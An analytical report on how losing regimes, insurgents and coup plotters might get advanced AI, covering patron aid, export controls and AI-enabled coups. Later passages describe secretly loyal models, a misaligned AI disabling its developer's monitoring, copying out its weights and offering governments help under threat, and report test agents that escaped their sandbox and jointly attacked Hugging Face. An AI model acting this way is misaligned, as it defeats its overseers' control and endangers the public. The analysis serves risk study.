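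Model weights could spread in the same way, but a sale is less likely than it sounds. A state that steals a frontier model gains most by keeping it secret, since every extra copy makes the laboratory more likely to discover the theft. A criminal gang would have more use for money than for the model, so it might first try to extort the laboratory, which can pay far more than an insurgency can. The buyer would also have to find the seller, move money despite sanctions and make sure the seller wasn't an undercover police officer.

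Stolen weights also lose value quickly. If open-weight models trail the frontier by four to eight months, a stolen model stays better than a free one for about that long. If a sale takes half a year to arrange, the buyer may end up with a model no better than one he could soon have downloaded for free. The advantage would last longer if the Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models. The House committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to those models.

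A desperate regime might do better by selling training secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts thought even weak attackers could get these secrets from people, for example through careless conversations. A regime without a large cluster of chips can't use such a secret itself, but it could offer it to a stronger state that can, in exchange for weapons or the use of that state's models.

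## What patrons supply to losing clients, and what they withhold

A powerful patron could send a losing regime a working AI system, the computers to run it and people to connect it to the regime's army, so the regime may not need to download or steal anything. But patrons seldom give a client the best they have. In past wars, they have often sent useful weapons late, limited the weapons' range, or stopped paying for the fuel and parts that kept them working.

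### South Vietnam: more aircraft than it could keep flying

In late 1972 the United States wanted to leave the Vietnam War, but South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, objected to a peace agreement that let North Vietnamese troops stay in his country. According to the official history from the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, President Nixon threatened to sign without him, while privately promising to "respond with full force" if the North broke the agreement. Nixon also ordered two large transfers of equipment, called Enhance and Enhance Plus. By the ceasefire in January 1973, South Vietnam had more tanks, artillery and aircraft than ever.

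South Vietnam's air force had 94% of its authorised staff, but poor supply and maintenance kept many of its aircraft on the ground. American analysts doubted that the South Vietnamese army could stop a major offensive without American air power. In August 1973 a congressional ban on American combat operations in Indochina took effect, so Nixon could no longer keep his promise to intervene.

Congress also cut military aid, from more than $2 billion in the 1973 fiscal year to $700 million in 1975. Oil prices had roughly quadrupled, so each dollar bought much less fuel. South Vietnam put aircraft into storage and rationed shells. *Vietnam* (Le Gro, 1985) describes the fighting in the Mekong Delta as a contest for the rice harvest, in which South Vietnamese forces had to cut the enemy's supply routes. That kind of war uses fuel and ammunition every week. Van Tien Dung, the general who led the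 North's final offensive, later wrote that shortages had cut South Vietnam's firepower by nearly 60% and its mobility by half.

Some former American officials blamed cuts in American aid for South Vietnam's collapse in April 1975. Others point to corruption, weak officers and President Thieu's sudden order to abandon the Central Highlands, which turned into a rout. Both explanations are probably right, since an army short of fuel copes worse with a bad order. North Vietnam captured much of the equipment the United States had supplied.

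### The Stinger: years of hesitation, then a disputed success

The mujahideen were Afghan rebels fighting Soviet troops and the government those troops protected. Soviet forces relied heavily on attack helicopters, and *The Cobra and the Mongoose* (Kunkle, 2023) notes that the Americans had done the same in Vietnam. The rebels had few weapons that could reach the helicopters. The United States had an effective one in the Stinger, a heat-seeking missile that one person can fire from the shoulder.

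American officials hesitated for years to give the Afghan rebels Stinger missiles. The CIA had been buying the rebels Soviet-designed weapons so that it could deny involvement, and a Stinger was obviously American. Officials also feared that Moscow would retaliate against Pakistan, which the arms passed through, that Soviet engineers would copy a captured Stinger, and that a rebel would sell one to terrorists who would shoot down an airliner. President Reagan approved the missiles in early 1986, and that September fighters near Jalalabad used them to shoot down three helicopters.

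Soviet pilots soon adapted by flying higher or at night, dropping flares and shielding their exhausts. This saved aircraft but made air support less useful to troops on the ground. An American army team later credited the rebels with hits on about 79% of their shots, but it relied largely on the rebels' own accounts.

The dates of the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan suggest that the Stinger missile only made the war more expensive for a government that already wanted to leave. Mikhail Gorbachev started pushing for a settlement in 1985, about eighteen months before the first Stinger arrived, and Soviet forces were still secure in their positions when the parties signed the withdrawal accords in April 1988. Others give the missile a larger role. The Diplomat's *Afghanistan and The Stinger Myth* (2015) reports that many American Cold War hawks think it forced the Soviet Union out, and Giller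 (2026), in *Guerillas, MANPADs, and How to Shift a Conflict*, calls its effect game-changing.

The Soviet Union did not go to war with Pakistan, but Washington was right to fear that Stingers would fall into other hands. Soviet special forces captured one just over three months after the missile's first use in Afghanistan, Iran obtained several, and the CIA spent much of the 1990s trying to buy back the rest.

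### Ukraine: limits on range, coverage and intelligence

American aid to Ukraine often came with restrictions. In June 2022 the United States sent HIMARS rocket launchers with rockets that fly about 80 km, but withheld the ATACMS missile, which the same launcher can fire up to 300 km. In December the Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon had secretly altered the launchers so that they couldn't fire ATACMS even if Ukraine got some elsewhere. A shorter-range version of the missile arrived in October 2023, and the 300 km version arrived the next spring. Ukraine didn't get permission to fire them deep into Russia until November 2024, and by then Russia had moved many of its aircraft out of range.

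The main concern was that Russia would escalate, and SpaceX, a private company, shared it. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea for a naval drone attack, because he thought agreeing would make SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. In February 2023 SpaceX's president said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control attack drones.

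In March 2025 the United States withdrew help that Ukraine was already using. After a public quarrel between Trump and Zelenskyy, Washington stopped arms deliveries on 3 March and had stopped sharing intelligence by 5 March. Maxar cut off the satellite images that Ukraine received through an American government programme. Arms deliveries and intelligence sharing resumed after 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

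During that week Russia was attacking the Ukrainian troops who had held part of its Kursk region since the previous August. On 8 March Russian soldiers came up behind them by crawling through a gas pipeline, and within days Russia retook Sudzha, the main town. Ukrainian officers said the pause had made it much harder to find and hit Russian forces. But Russian drones had been attacking the only good supply road for weeks, and Ukraine might have lost the town anyway. The pause probably increased Ukraine's losses during the retreat. Ukraine could still use its own long-range weapons, and it sent more than 300 drones into Russia the night before the Americans ended the pause.

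### Why patrons hold back

These cases suggest four reasons patrons withhold support. A patron worries that its enemies will capture and copy what it sends, and that the other side will hit back harder, perhaps at the patron itself. It also worries about being dragged into a war it doesn't want, because a client who feels well protected may take more risks. Finally, it wants to keep something to bargain with.

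AI could increase patrons' risk of being dragged into their clients' wars. Kempkey and colleagues argue that Cold War patrons could often restrain their clients because decisions took hours and patrons could plausibly deny involvement. They think autonomous weapons and faster decisions would weaken both safeguards. If a client's drone picks its own target and kills a rival power's soldiers, the patron that supplied it has less time to explain.

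How close the client is to collapse affects the risk of leakage. Let *p* be the client's chance of survival without new aid, and suppose the aid adds *d* to it. The client's survival is worth *V* to the patron, the aid costs *c*, and the patron loses *L* if the enemy gets the technology. Assume the enemy gets it only if the client falls. The patron gains by sending the aid when

*d* × *V* > *c* + (1 − *p* − *d*) × *L*.

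Suppose *V* is 100, *d* is 10 percentage points, *c* is 2 and *L* is 15. The aid is then worth 10 to the patron. If the client has a 70% chance of survival, the aid raises it to 80% and costs 2 + 0.2 × 15 = 5, so the patron sends it. If the client has only a 10% chance, the aid raises it by the same amount, to 20%, but costs 2 + 0.8 × 15 = 14, so the patron withholds it.

Some patrons do give more as a client nears collapse. In this example, a patron that valued the client's survival at 200 would gain 20 from the aid and would send it even to the weaker client. Patrons may value a client this highly because they have bases there, think other allies are watching, or have already spent so much on it. But if the client is so close to defeat that the aid would raise its chance of survival by only one percentage point, the patron would gain 2, which is less than the leakage risk, so it would withhold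 the aid.

Moscow kept backing the Afghan government after Soviet troops left in February 1989. Weitz argues in *Moscow's Endgame in Afghanistan* that this strategy almost succeeded. The rebels fought so badly that their disappointed foreign backers wavered in their support, and only the unexpected collapse of the Soviet government ended Moscow's effort. In Syria in late 2024, Russia and Iran did much less for Bashar al-Assad. Both were occupied with other wars, and his army was falling apart too fast for more weapons to help.

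The calculation leaves out leaks before a collapse, such as the captured Stinger, but it shows why the form of the aid matters so much. If the patron can switch the technology off when the client falls, *L* is close to zero and the cost in the example drops to about 2. The patron then helps even the client with a 10% chance. Patrons can supply AI without handing it over, which they can't do with most weapons.

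### Hosted access: the easiest AI to give and to take away

With hosted access, the client's army gets only a login. The enemy can capture only the client's own device, and the patron can cut the client off within minutes. The patron may also be able to read what the client asks, including its battle plans if it uses the model to make them. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) takes this point from research on financial networks, where whoever controls the hub can cut off users or watch them.

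On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including access by the company's own foreign employees (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

Washington and Anthropic disagreed about whether this was necessary. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a serious way around Fable 5's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only minor weaknesses that other public models could find. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, users abroad got Fable 5 back on 1 July with tighter safeguards, while Mythos 5 went only to approved American institutions and some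 trusted partners.

An allied army that had built its planning around Fable 5 would have lost it for 19 days, more than twice as long as the 2025 intelligence pause. Buying through a large cloud company would not have helped, because those customers lost access at the same time. Nobody had aimed the order at a client, but in a war a patron could use the same power to make a client accept a ceasefire, as Washington did by pausing intelligence in 2025.

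The legal basis for such orders is uncertain. Rozenshtein notes that American export law has not traditionally treated a foreigner's use of software on an American server as an export. Harvard Law Review calls it unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a prompt from abroad. But Anthropic obeyed such an order within hours, and a besieged government can't wait for a court to rule.

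A client also depends on the company that owns the model. Anthropic and OpenAI publish lists of the countries they serve, and these have left out Russia, Iran, China and North Korea. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies more than half owned by companies from unsupported regions. At the time, its list included Ukraine but not the Donetsk region, so as worded it excluded even a headquarters in the part of Donetsk that Ukraine held.

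OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict military use. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military work in January 2024 but still bans using its models to develop weapons. Anthropic also forbids weapons design, though it has agreed to different terms with some government customers. In early 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon tried to label it a "supply chain risk". If a developer will refuse its own government, a client can't assume that its patron's promise covers every use the client wants.

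### A finished product with the model sealed inside

A patron can also supply AI as part of a weapon. In 2025 the Pentagon paid the drone software company Auterion about $50 million to supply Ukraine with 33,000 drone guidance kits, or about $1,500 per kit. Ukraine was already making similar modules, so the Pentagon had little to lose if Russia captured one.

Unlike hosted access, a sealed product keeps working when the internet fails. The patron can also limit what it does, as the Pentagon did with the HIMARS launchers. A drone's software could keep it from flying outside a certain area, or stop working unless the patron sends a new code every 30 days. A patron that lost patience could then shut the system down within a month. The Stinger had no such control, so the CIA had to try to buy the missiles back.

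But anyone who holds the hardware can eventually break a software lock. An enemy that captures a drone can take as long as it likes to extract the model, and a desperate client has a strong reason to break the lock too. Patrons therefore have good reason to seal small models into weapons but keep their best general models on their own computers, because an enemy would gain far more from capturing a server with a frontier model on it than from capturing a drone.

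Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists high-performance AI agents for defence systems among the technologies that Beijing proposes to ban from export, along with AI that writes malicious code capable of attacking such systems. New controls on drone-related items took effect on 18 November. The proposed ban would stop a Chinese company from selling such agents abroad on its own initiative, but it presumably wouldn't stop the Chinese government from arming a client.

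### Giving away the weights

A patron that gives a client model weights can't take them back, and the client could sell a copy. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries without their own frontier laboratories to store weights on their own machines as a fallback, keep enough computers to run them, and practise switching over. They estimate that this would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for a national service covering government and critical infrastructure. A besieged headquarters would need much less.

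They also point to satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. That possibility led Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. A client would have similar reasons to want its own model weights.

Patrons have little reason to give clients the weights of their frontier models. The weights would put a client ahead of the free models for only a few months, as stolen weights would, but the risk of a leak would be permanent. A patron that wants to share its best model gets most of the benefit by hosting it for the client.

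Most losing clients would find it more useful to receive what they can't download. The patron could send two or three servers, spare parts, and a few engineers who have connected a model to an army before, along with one of the free models, without revealing any secrets from its own laboratories. But the client would then depend on the patron for parts and skilled people, as South Vietnam did. If it lost its patron, it would still have the weights but might not be able to repair the servers.

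### What American and Chinese rules allow

The two countries with the strongest models now regulate different forms of supply, as the table shows.

| Form of supply | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | No general licence rule, but Commerce cut off two models by letter in June 2026 | Outside the proposed controls |
| Weights | No longer has a specific export category | Proposed licences for the largest or best models |
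| Rented computing power | Licences for large amounts going to companies from 22 arms-embargoed countries or Macau | Not addressed as a separate category |

In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export-control category for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration never enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a rule in force since 19 November formally removed it. The Commerce Department can still send a particular company a letter requiring it to get a licence, as it did in June.

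The same rule applies to data centres anywhere that use advanced chips covered by American controls, and limits how much computing power they may provide to certain foreign companies. The Commerce bureau that issued the rule says it is meant to stop customers from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries (BIS, 2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Afghanistan, Belarus, Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya and North Korea among the countries affected, as well as China.

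The US rule on remote access to AI chips abroad sets a limit far above what a desperate regime would need. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the combined computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. That is more than 90 servers at eight chips each, and one server is enough for a headquarters. The rule targets Chinese companies that train large models. Iran and North Korea face much wider sanctions that also cover small deals, but a regime that found a willing host in a third country would stay well below this limit.

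China published its draft on 16 October. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that it would require a licence to export the core technology of a model, including its weights, if the model meets any of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on some public measure, such as performance, safety or number of requests.

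No Chinese model is thought to have passed the first test by late October. Four, including Kimi K3, had passed the second. The third is vague enough to cover almost any popular model.

The draft has large exceptions. It does not apply to technology already in the public domain, so K3's published weights remain free to use. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* says the government will automatically approve open-source exports once a company registers them. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the controls would not cover websites, apps and other hosted services, even those running on a restricted model. But according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export. The consultation closed on 15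 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the list as a proposal on 3 December. Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies.

Beijing's approach would suit a patron that wants to keep control. A client could use a Chinese model through a website, but the model's Chinese owner can cut off access. A Chinese company that wanted to install a new model above the thresholds in the client's own data centre would need Beijing's approval. Beijing could grant one licence as a favour and refuse the next if the client disappointed it.

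Some people doubt that export controls work on software. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that such controls need a physical object to track. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that two Chinese companies released capable open-weight models in the week of the American cut-off, and concludes that a control can provide only "friction and time". But a regime six months from collapse could lose its war because of a six-month delay, even though the same delay may matter little to a large state with years to spare.

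### What patrons have given insurgents

States have long armed insurgents, and Ukraine reportedly did so while fighting for its own survival. In December 2024, rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) overthrew Assad. The Washington Post then reported that Ukrainian intelligence had sent HTS about 20 experienced drone operators and 150 FPV drones four to five weeks earlier. Protz (2024), in *Ukraine supposedly sent UAVs and drone operators to aid insurgents in Syria*, summarises the report and says the aim was to threaten Russian interests in the region.

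The evidence comes from unnamed sources. Reuters reports that Russia had already accused Ukraine of supplying and training the rebels, without offering proof, and that Ukraine's foreign ministry "categorically" rejected the accusation at the time. Responsible Statecraft says the New York Times had reported that Ukraine and the rebels also cooperated in other ways, including medical help and countering Russian misinformation.

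The 150 drones can't have decided the war by themselves. The Russian plan mentioned earlier allotted 560 drones a day to one zone in Ukraine, and at that rate 150 would have lasted less than seven hours. Western intelligence sources thought the Ukrainian aid played only a modest role in Assad's fall, according to Russia Matters' *Ukraine Helped Syrian Rebels Deliver Blow to Russia* (2024). HTS also had its own drone programme. GNET (2024) describes rocket-propelled drones that struck far behind the front, and crews who trained on flight simulators and then in the field. GNET thinks outside help probably improved the group's drone capabilities. The 20 operators may have mattered more than the drones, because they could pass on what they had learned fighting Russia.

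Washington has to consider this kind of onward transfer when it arms Ukraine. A client with its own enemies may pass on weapons, people or software to groups its patron would never have armed. A group that received a model's weights could keep copying them for years, whereas drones are used up within weeks.

None of the reports says that the drones sent to Syria had AI guidance. There seems to be no confirmed case of any patron giving an insurgent group advanced AI, whether as hosted access, a sealed product or weights. Nor is any patron known to have given a losing client state the weights of a closed frontier model. Patrons have openly shared narrower aid with states at war, such as guidance kits, targeting software and the intelligence used by both.

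The lack of known cases is weaker evidence that patrons withhold AI than it would be for missiles. Soviet troops could use a captured Stinger as proof of American involvement. With AI, a patron could give an insurgency an account on a hosted model under a false name, and the only complete record would be on the patron's own computers.

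## Insiders: coup plotters who already have access to state or laboratory AI

An insider does not need to acquire strong AI, because the institution he wants to take over already has it. Someone else has installed it, powered it and connected it to the army. His difficulty is that its owners would forbid what he plans to do with it, so he has to succeed before they notice and stop him.

*AI Integrity* (2026) compares the people who might secretly tamper with AI models. The only method it lists for terrorists is planting bad examples in public training data. An insider can reach a developer's training computers directly, but is limited to his own access and expertise. An officer with a login to a targeting system can likewise reach that system directly, within the same limits.

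This route also requires an institution with strong AI, and most coups happen in countries without one. Officers seized power in Madagascar in October 2025 and in Guinea-Bissau a month later, and neither army is known to have strong AI.

### Three ways to seize power with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could make coups possible even in established democracies, where they are now very rare. The paper, from the AI strategy research group Forethought, starts from the fact that even dictators need other people, who can leak plans, go on strike or refuse to shoot. It describes three ways AI could remove that check. All three assume AI far more capable than that of April 2025, and better than top human experts at tasks such as hacking, designing weapons and planning political strategy.

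A head of state could insist that military robots obey him personally, since he is formally the commander-in-chief. Forethought imagines a crisis in which an army buys robots in a hurry, and the developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without deciding which takes priority. Generals and company executives might get similar obedience from the systems they control.

Hardware is the weakest step in the plan, which needs machines that can fully replace soldiers, in large enough numbers to overpower or deter the rest of the army. The drones in Ukraine can hit a truck but can't guard a ministry. The law may be less of an obstacle than it seems. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson said a robot army loyal to the president would go against the intention of the US Constitution, but he wasn't confident that the text rules it out.

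Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as one deliberately given to a model so that it advances a particular actor's interests without this being disclosed. Forethought thinks executives at leading AI companies are the most likely to try it. A chief executive could replace his engineers with AI that obeys him, then order it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to the systems it designed, including, eventually, those an army buys. This requires AI that can do AI research with almost no human help.

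Staff below the chief executive might also be able to train a loyalty into a model. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that the people who shape a model's character late in training are best placed to do this, ideally with help from the team that would test for such a loyalty.

Plotters who build a secret loyalty into an AI would find it hard to keep hidden. As Davidson points out, someone could store a copy of the model's weights and find the loyalty five years later with a better test. An army would also use hundreds of specialised systems, and the plotters would have to build the loyalty into enough of them without a contractor noticing.

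Experiments so far suggest that detecting a secret loyalty depends on what the auditors can see. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave small models a hidden loyalty to a politician. Audits that only questioned the models mostly missed it, even when the auditors knew which politician to ask about, while a check of the training data found the planted examples. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper by Kwon and colleagues, is fairly hopeful because a secret loyalty has to favour somebody in particular, which gives defenders something to look for. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that this helps less than one might expect.

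A few executives or officials could keep the strongest AI for themselves and use it to hack the army's systems, design new weapons or outmanoeuvre their opponents. Forethought expects companies to restrict dangerous abilities as models improve, but warns that a chief executive or head of state could demand an exemption.

A coup by exclusive access needs the most advanced AI of the three routes, because the plotters' AI has to beat whatever everyone else has. Their lead may be too small. In 2026 open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones. Forethought argues that a few months could be an enormous lead once AI speeds up its own development, but no one has yet observed such a lead. The plotters would also have to turn the AI's advice into physical force. Davidson called a coup by exclusive access alone "a lot less clear" than one that also uses loyal machines.

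In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers in an army rely on the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it so that it tells everyone the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This requires no robots, and of all the scenarios it comes closest to something officers below the top ranks could attempt.

### Estimates, objections and safeguards

Asked how likely an AI-enabled coup is in the United States, Davidson said 10%, "but it's very made up". He based this on two uncertain steps, that a leader tries something egregious and that it works, and gave each about 40%. Multiplying these gives 16%, and he wondered whether the total should be higher because either a company or a president could do it. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, the page for another interview with him, gives the 10% as the probability over the next 30 years.

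Because so little evidence supports the number, his rankings are more informative. He thinks autocracies such as China and Russia are at greater risk than the United States, since their leaders have already done half the work of seizing power. He sees advantages for both a company and a president. The company has the best AI by default, while the president would have to take control of it. But the president can act openly and claim a legitimate reason for each step, whereas the company has to hide what it is doing.

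Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objected that a company able to hide a loyalty in its AI should worry that the AI is hiding aims of its own. Davidson replied that the company could keep some tests that it never taught the AI to pass, and that it would probably have released the model anyway. But he conceded that a company planning a coup would have to push its AI into the army faster than its rivals, and would hesitate to do so if it feared misalignment.

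Filan also asked why other people wouldn't use AI to stop the coup. Davidson answered that they couldn't install their own software on robots the government controls, and that if the plotters had exclusive access to their AI, nobody else would have AI as good.

 

Forethought's proposed safeguards fall on both companies and governments:

- Developers should train AI to follow the law and to refuse to help insert secret loyalties.
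- No single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, and large orders should need several officials' approval.
- Armies should buy from several independent suppliers. Davidson suggests letting one company's AI control a robot while another's can shut it down.
- Auditors should see the training data and the model's internals, and security should hold even against a company's most senior staff.
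- Several independent bodies should have access to the strongest abilities, so that no small group has them alone.

A leader who wanted power could try to remove these protections. Forethought accepts this but argues that a government can't change a supplier's contract terms by itself, and that many potential plotters are opportunists who would act only if they found an easy opening.

The last safeguard, sharing access to strong AI, makes it harder to keep that AI from desperate outsiders, because each additional holder is another place to steal it from. Forethought would share military and hacking abilities only with vetted bodies, but would make skills such as strategy and planning public where possible, so a losing regime would get those too. Forethought thinks sharing these skills is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

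### What plotters need other officers to believe

Davidson's account of how coups work without AI relies on *Seizing Power* (2014), by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Singh argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid killing each other and to end up on the winning side, so each officer acts on what he expects the others to do. Plotters seize radio stations and famous buildings to make their victory look settled.

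Suppose an officer thinks a coup has a chance *q* of succeeding. If he joins, he gains 10 if it succeeds and loses 100 if it fails. If he resists, he loses 100 if it succeeds and gains 10 if it fails. If he stays out of it, he loses 5 if it succeeds, because the new rulers won't trust him, and nothing if it fails. He joins when

10*q* − 100(1 − *q*) > −5*q*,

which means that *q* has to be above about 87%. By the same method, he resists only when *q* is below about 10%. Anywhere in between, he waits.

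On these invented numbers, plotters need most of the army only to stay unsure, not to support them, while a small force carries out the coup. This is how a few battalions have sometimes been enough.

### Turkey, 15 July 2016

The Turkish officers who tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in July 2016 were probably desperate in the sense used here. The government blames followers of the cleric Fethullah Gülen, who denied involvement. A military promotions board was due to meet within weeks, and suspected Gülen supporters could expect it to end their careers.

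The plotters in Turkey's 2016 coup attempt had plenty of force. The Turkish General Staff later counted 8,651 participants, about 1.5% of the armed forces, with 35 aircraft, 37 helicopters and 74 tanks. The plotters took the army's top general, Hulusi Akar, hostage, blocked the Bosphorus bridges in Istanbul and occupied the state broadcaster.

The plotters had planned to start at 3 a.m., when most people would be asleep. But an army pilot warned the intelligence service the afternoon before, and commanders restricted military flights. The plotters brought the start forward to the evening, when people were still in the streets and watching television.

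They also failed to control communications. Shortly after midnight they forced a newsreader at the state broadcaster to read their statement, but private channels and the mobile network kept working. Erdoğan had left his holiday hotel before the team sent to seize him arrived. At about half past midnight he appeared on CNN Türk by video call on a presenter's phone and asked people to go out and resist.

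Above all, the plotters lacked cooperation. Akar refused to endorse them, and the commander of the First Army in Istanbul condemned the coup on television. Police fought back and crowds surrounded the tanks. Some soldiers fired on civilians, while some conscripts said their officers had told them it was an exercise. By morning the troops on the bridge were surrendering. About 250 people had died, not counting the plotters. In Singh's terms, the coup failed because Erdoğan's call and the generals' statements led undecided officers to expect it to fail.

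### What the AI of 2026 could have changed

A language model could have rewritten the plotters' orders within minutes when they changed the start time, but it couldn't have emptied the streets. It might also have reduced the number of staff officers who had to know the plan. That wouldn't have prevented this leak, because it came from a pilot, and plotters who use helicopters have to tell some pilots.

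AI-assisted hacking would probably have been too slow on the night of the coup attempt. Even GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours for the hardest British test network. At that speed, an attack that began when the soldiers blocked the bridges, at about 10 p.m., would have finished early the next afternoon, but Erdoğan landed in Istanbul before 4 a.m. The plotters could have broken in weeks earlier, at the risk of discovery. But shutting down the mobile network would also have hurt them, because some were coordinating through WhatsApp.

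AI from 2026 would have helped the plotters most by faking endorsements. They held Akar but couldn't make him speak for them, and a convincing fake of him backing the coup might have kept some commanders undecided for another hour or two. The plotters could also have claimed that Erdoğan's video call was fake. But other generals could still have appeared live on private television channels, and officers who knew each other could have phoned to check.

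AI could have helped the plotters least with securing cooperation. They needed people to hold bridges, guard studios and arrest a president, in front of crowds, for as long as it took, and no AI system in service in 2026 can replace soldiers in those tasks. Better targeting would not have solved this problem, since the plotters already had fighter jets and bombed parliament with them.

The government would also have had AI. Its intelligence service had a warning by mid-afternoon but didn't grasp the scale of the plot. Software that flagged unusual orders and vehicle movements might have helped, though some plotters worked in the General Staff and could have seen the same alerts.

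### Who could use which systems in 2026

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a site offering Google's Gemini for unclassified work, to about three million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors. By February 2026 the Pentagon had counted more than a million users and was adding OpenAI's ChatGPT. Forethought's hacked-adviser scenario would be harder to carry out in an army that uses several companies' models, though a single site serving them all could be a shared weak point.

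Fewer people can use the systems that matter more in a war. Maven had more than 20,000 users in 2025. In June 2025, Anthropic began offering versions of Claude for classified work, which it said refused less often when handling classified material. OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to supply models for classified networks and said its own safeguards would still apply there.

Anyone who logs in to a Pentagon network accepts a notice that the government may monitor what they do. Monitoring is a serious risk for a plotter who spends months preparing, but it hardly matters on the night of the coup if nobody reads the logs until morning.

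An officer plotting a coup would be better off getting general advice from a downloaded model, which keeps no records for his superiors to find. Only insider access would give him a system connected to live military data, such as Maven, and he would still have to persuade somebody to fly the aircraft.

Laboratory staff, by contrast, may have access to powerful AI but command no troops. According to Forethought, employees in April 2025 had access to "helpful-only" models, which have few safety guardrails, months before the public got a restricted version. A rogue employee might therefore be able to use the world's best hacking assistant for a short time. None of the leading companies appears to have published how many of its staff could use such models in 2026, though some outsiders could, including the British government's testers.

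### A serving leader has years

A head of state who wants to escape the limits on his power can work slowly, so he doesn't need every officer to believe on one particular night that he will win. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy in the late 20th century but was widely seen as authoritarian by 2020. Such a leader can choose which company supplies the army, write the rules the army's AI follows, and replace officials who object.

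He also has more use for the AI that already exists. Forethought notes that governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use, and that cheap AI labour would let a leader watch his opponents and prosecute them selectively. By the earlier estimate, one server can process as much text as about 4,500 people can read, enough to search a whole officer corps's messages every day for signs of a plot, though it would also flag some loyal officers.

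Detecting coup plots may be the most valuable use of AI for a leader who is losing a war. Defeat raises his risk of a coup, and catching the plotters early could keep him in office even if it does nothing at the front. If he expects to fall within months, he probably won't have time to build an automated army under his control, but he could be using AI to monitor his generals' messages within weeks.

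## An uncontrolled AI system that offers its help

A misaligned AI that had escaped its developer might have reasons to seek out a desperate customer, whereas patrons, thieves and developers all have reasons to refuse one. The customer's poverty would matter less because the AI would supply the capability itself. It could also do some of the engineering work that a besieged regime doesn't have the staff to do.

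In the 2023 podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked the AI-risk researcher Carl Shulman how a misaligned AI might take power. Shulman suggested that an AI could copy its weights out of its developer's computers and then approach governments that were behind in AI, such as North Korea, China and Russia. A government that agreed would provide workers and sites for robots or data centres that the AI controlled, in return for technology to catch up with the United States and its allies. If a government hesitated, the AI could point out that the country's rivals were pulling ahead anyway, or that somebody else might take the deal.

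Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies, but said the AI could pose as a criminal gang in need of servers. Shulman replied that the AI would have plenty of arguments. It could promise to treat its partners well afterwards, which might be easy for it to do, and it could add threats, such as biological weapons. He compared such an alliance to the Spanish conquest of Mexico, in which local enemies of the Aztecs did most of the fighting and then gradually lost their own independence.

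Before discussing escape, Shulman considers an AI that has secretly disabled its developer's monitoring. It might do better to stay where it is, because large data centres are easy to identify and people would keep building whatever it needed. Leaving early makes more sense for an AI that expects its developer to catch it or replace it with a newer model. Such an AI would itself be gambling for resurrection, since it would lose everything by waiting.

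For an AI's offer of help to affect a war, the AI must act outside its developer's control, keep enough computers and money to run, have something the army needs, make its offer believable and find someone who accepts. Nobody seems to have reported an AI offering itself to a side in a war, so the evidence is about these steps individually.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of AI agents acting outside their developer's control is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software by using a particular flaw. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, but some left their test environment, reached the internet and began communicating through an improvised message board.

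OpenAI opened the records to two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 joined the attack. Around 95% of those involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

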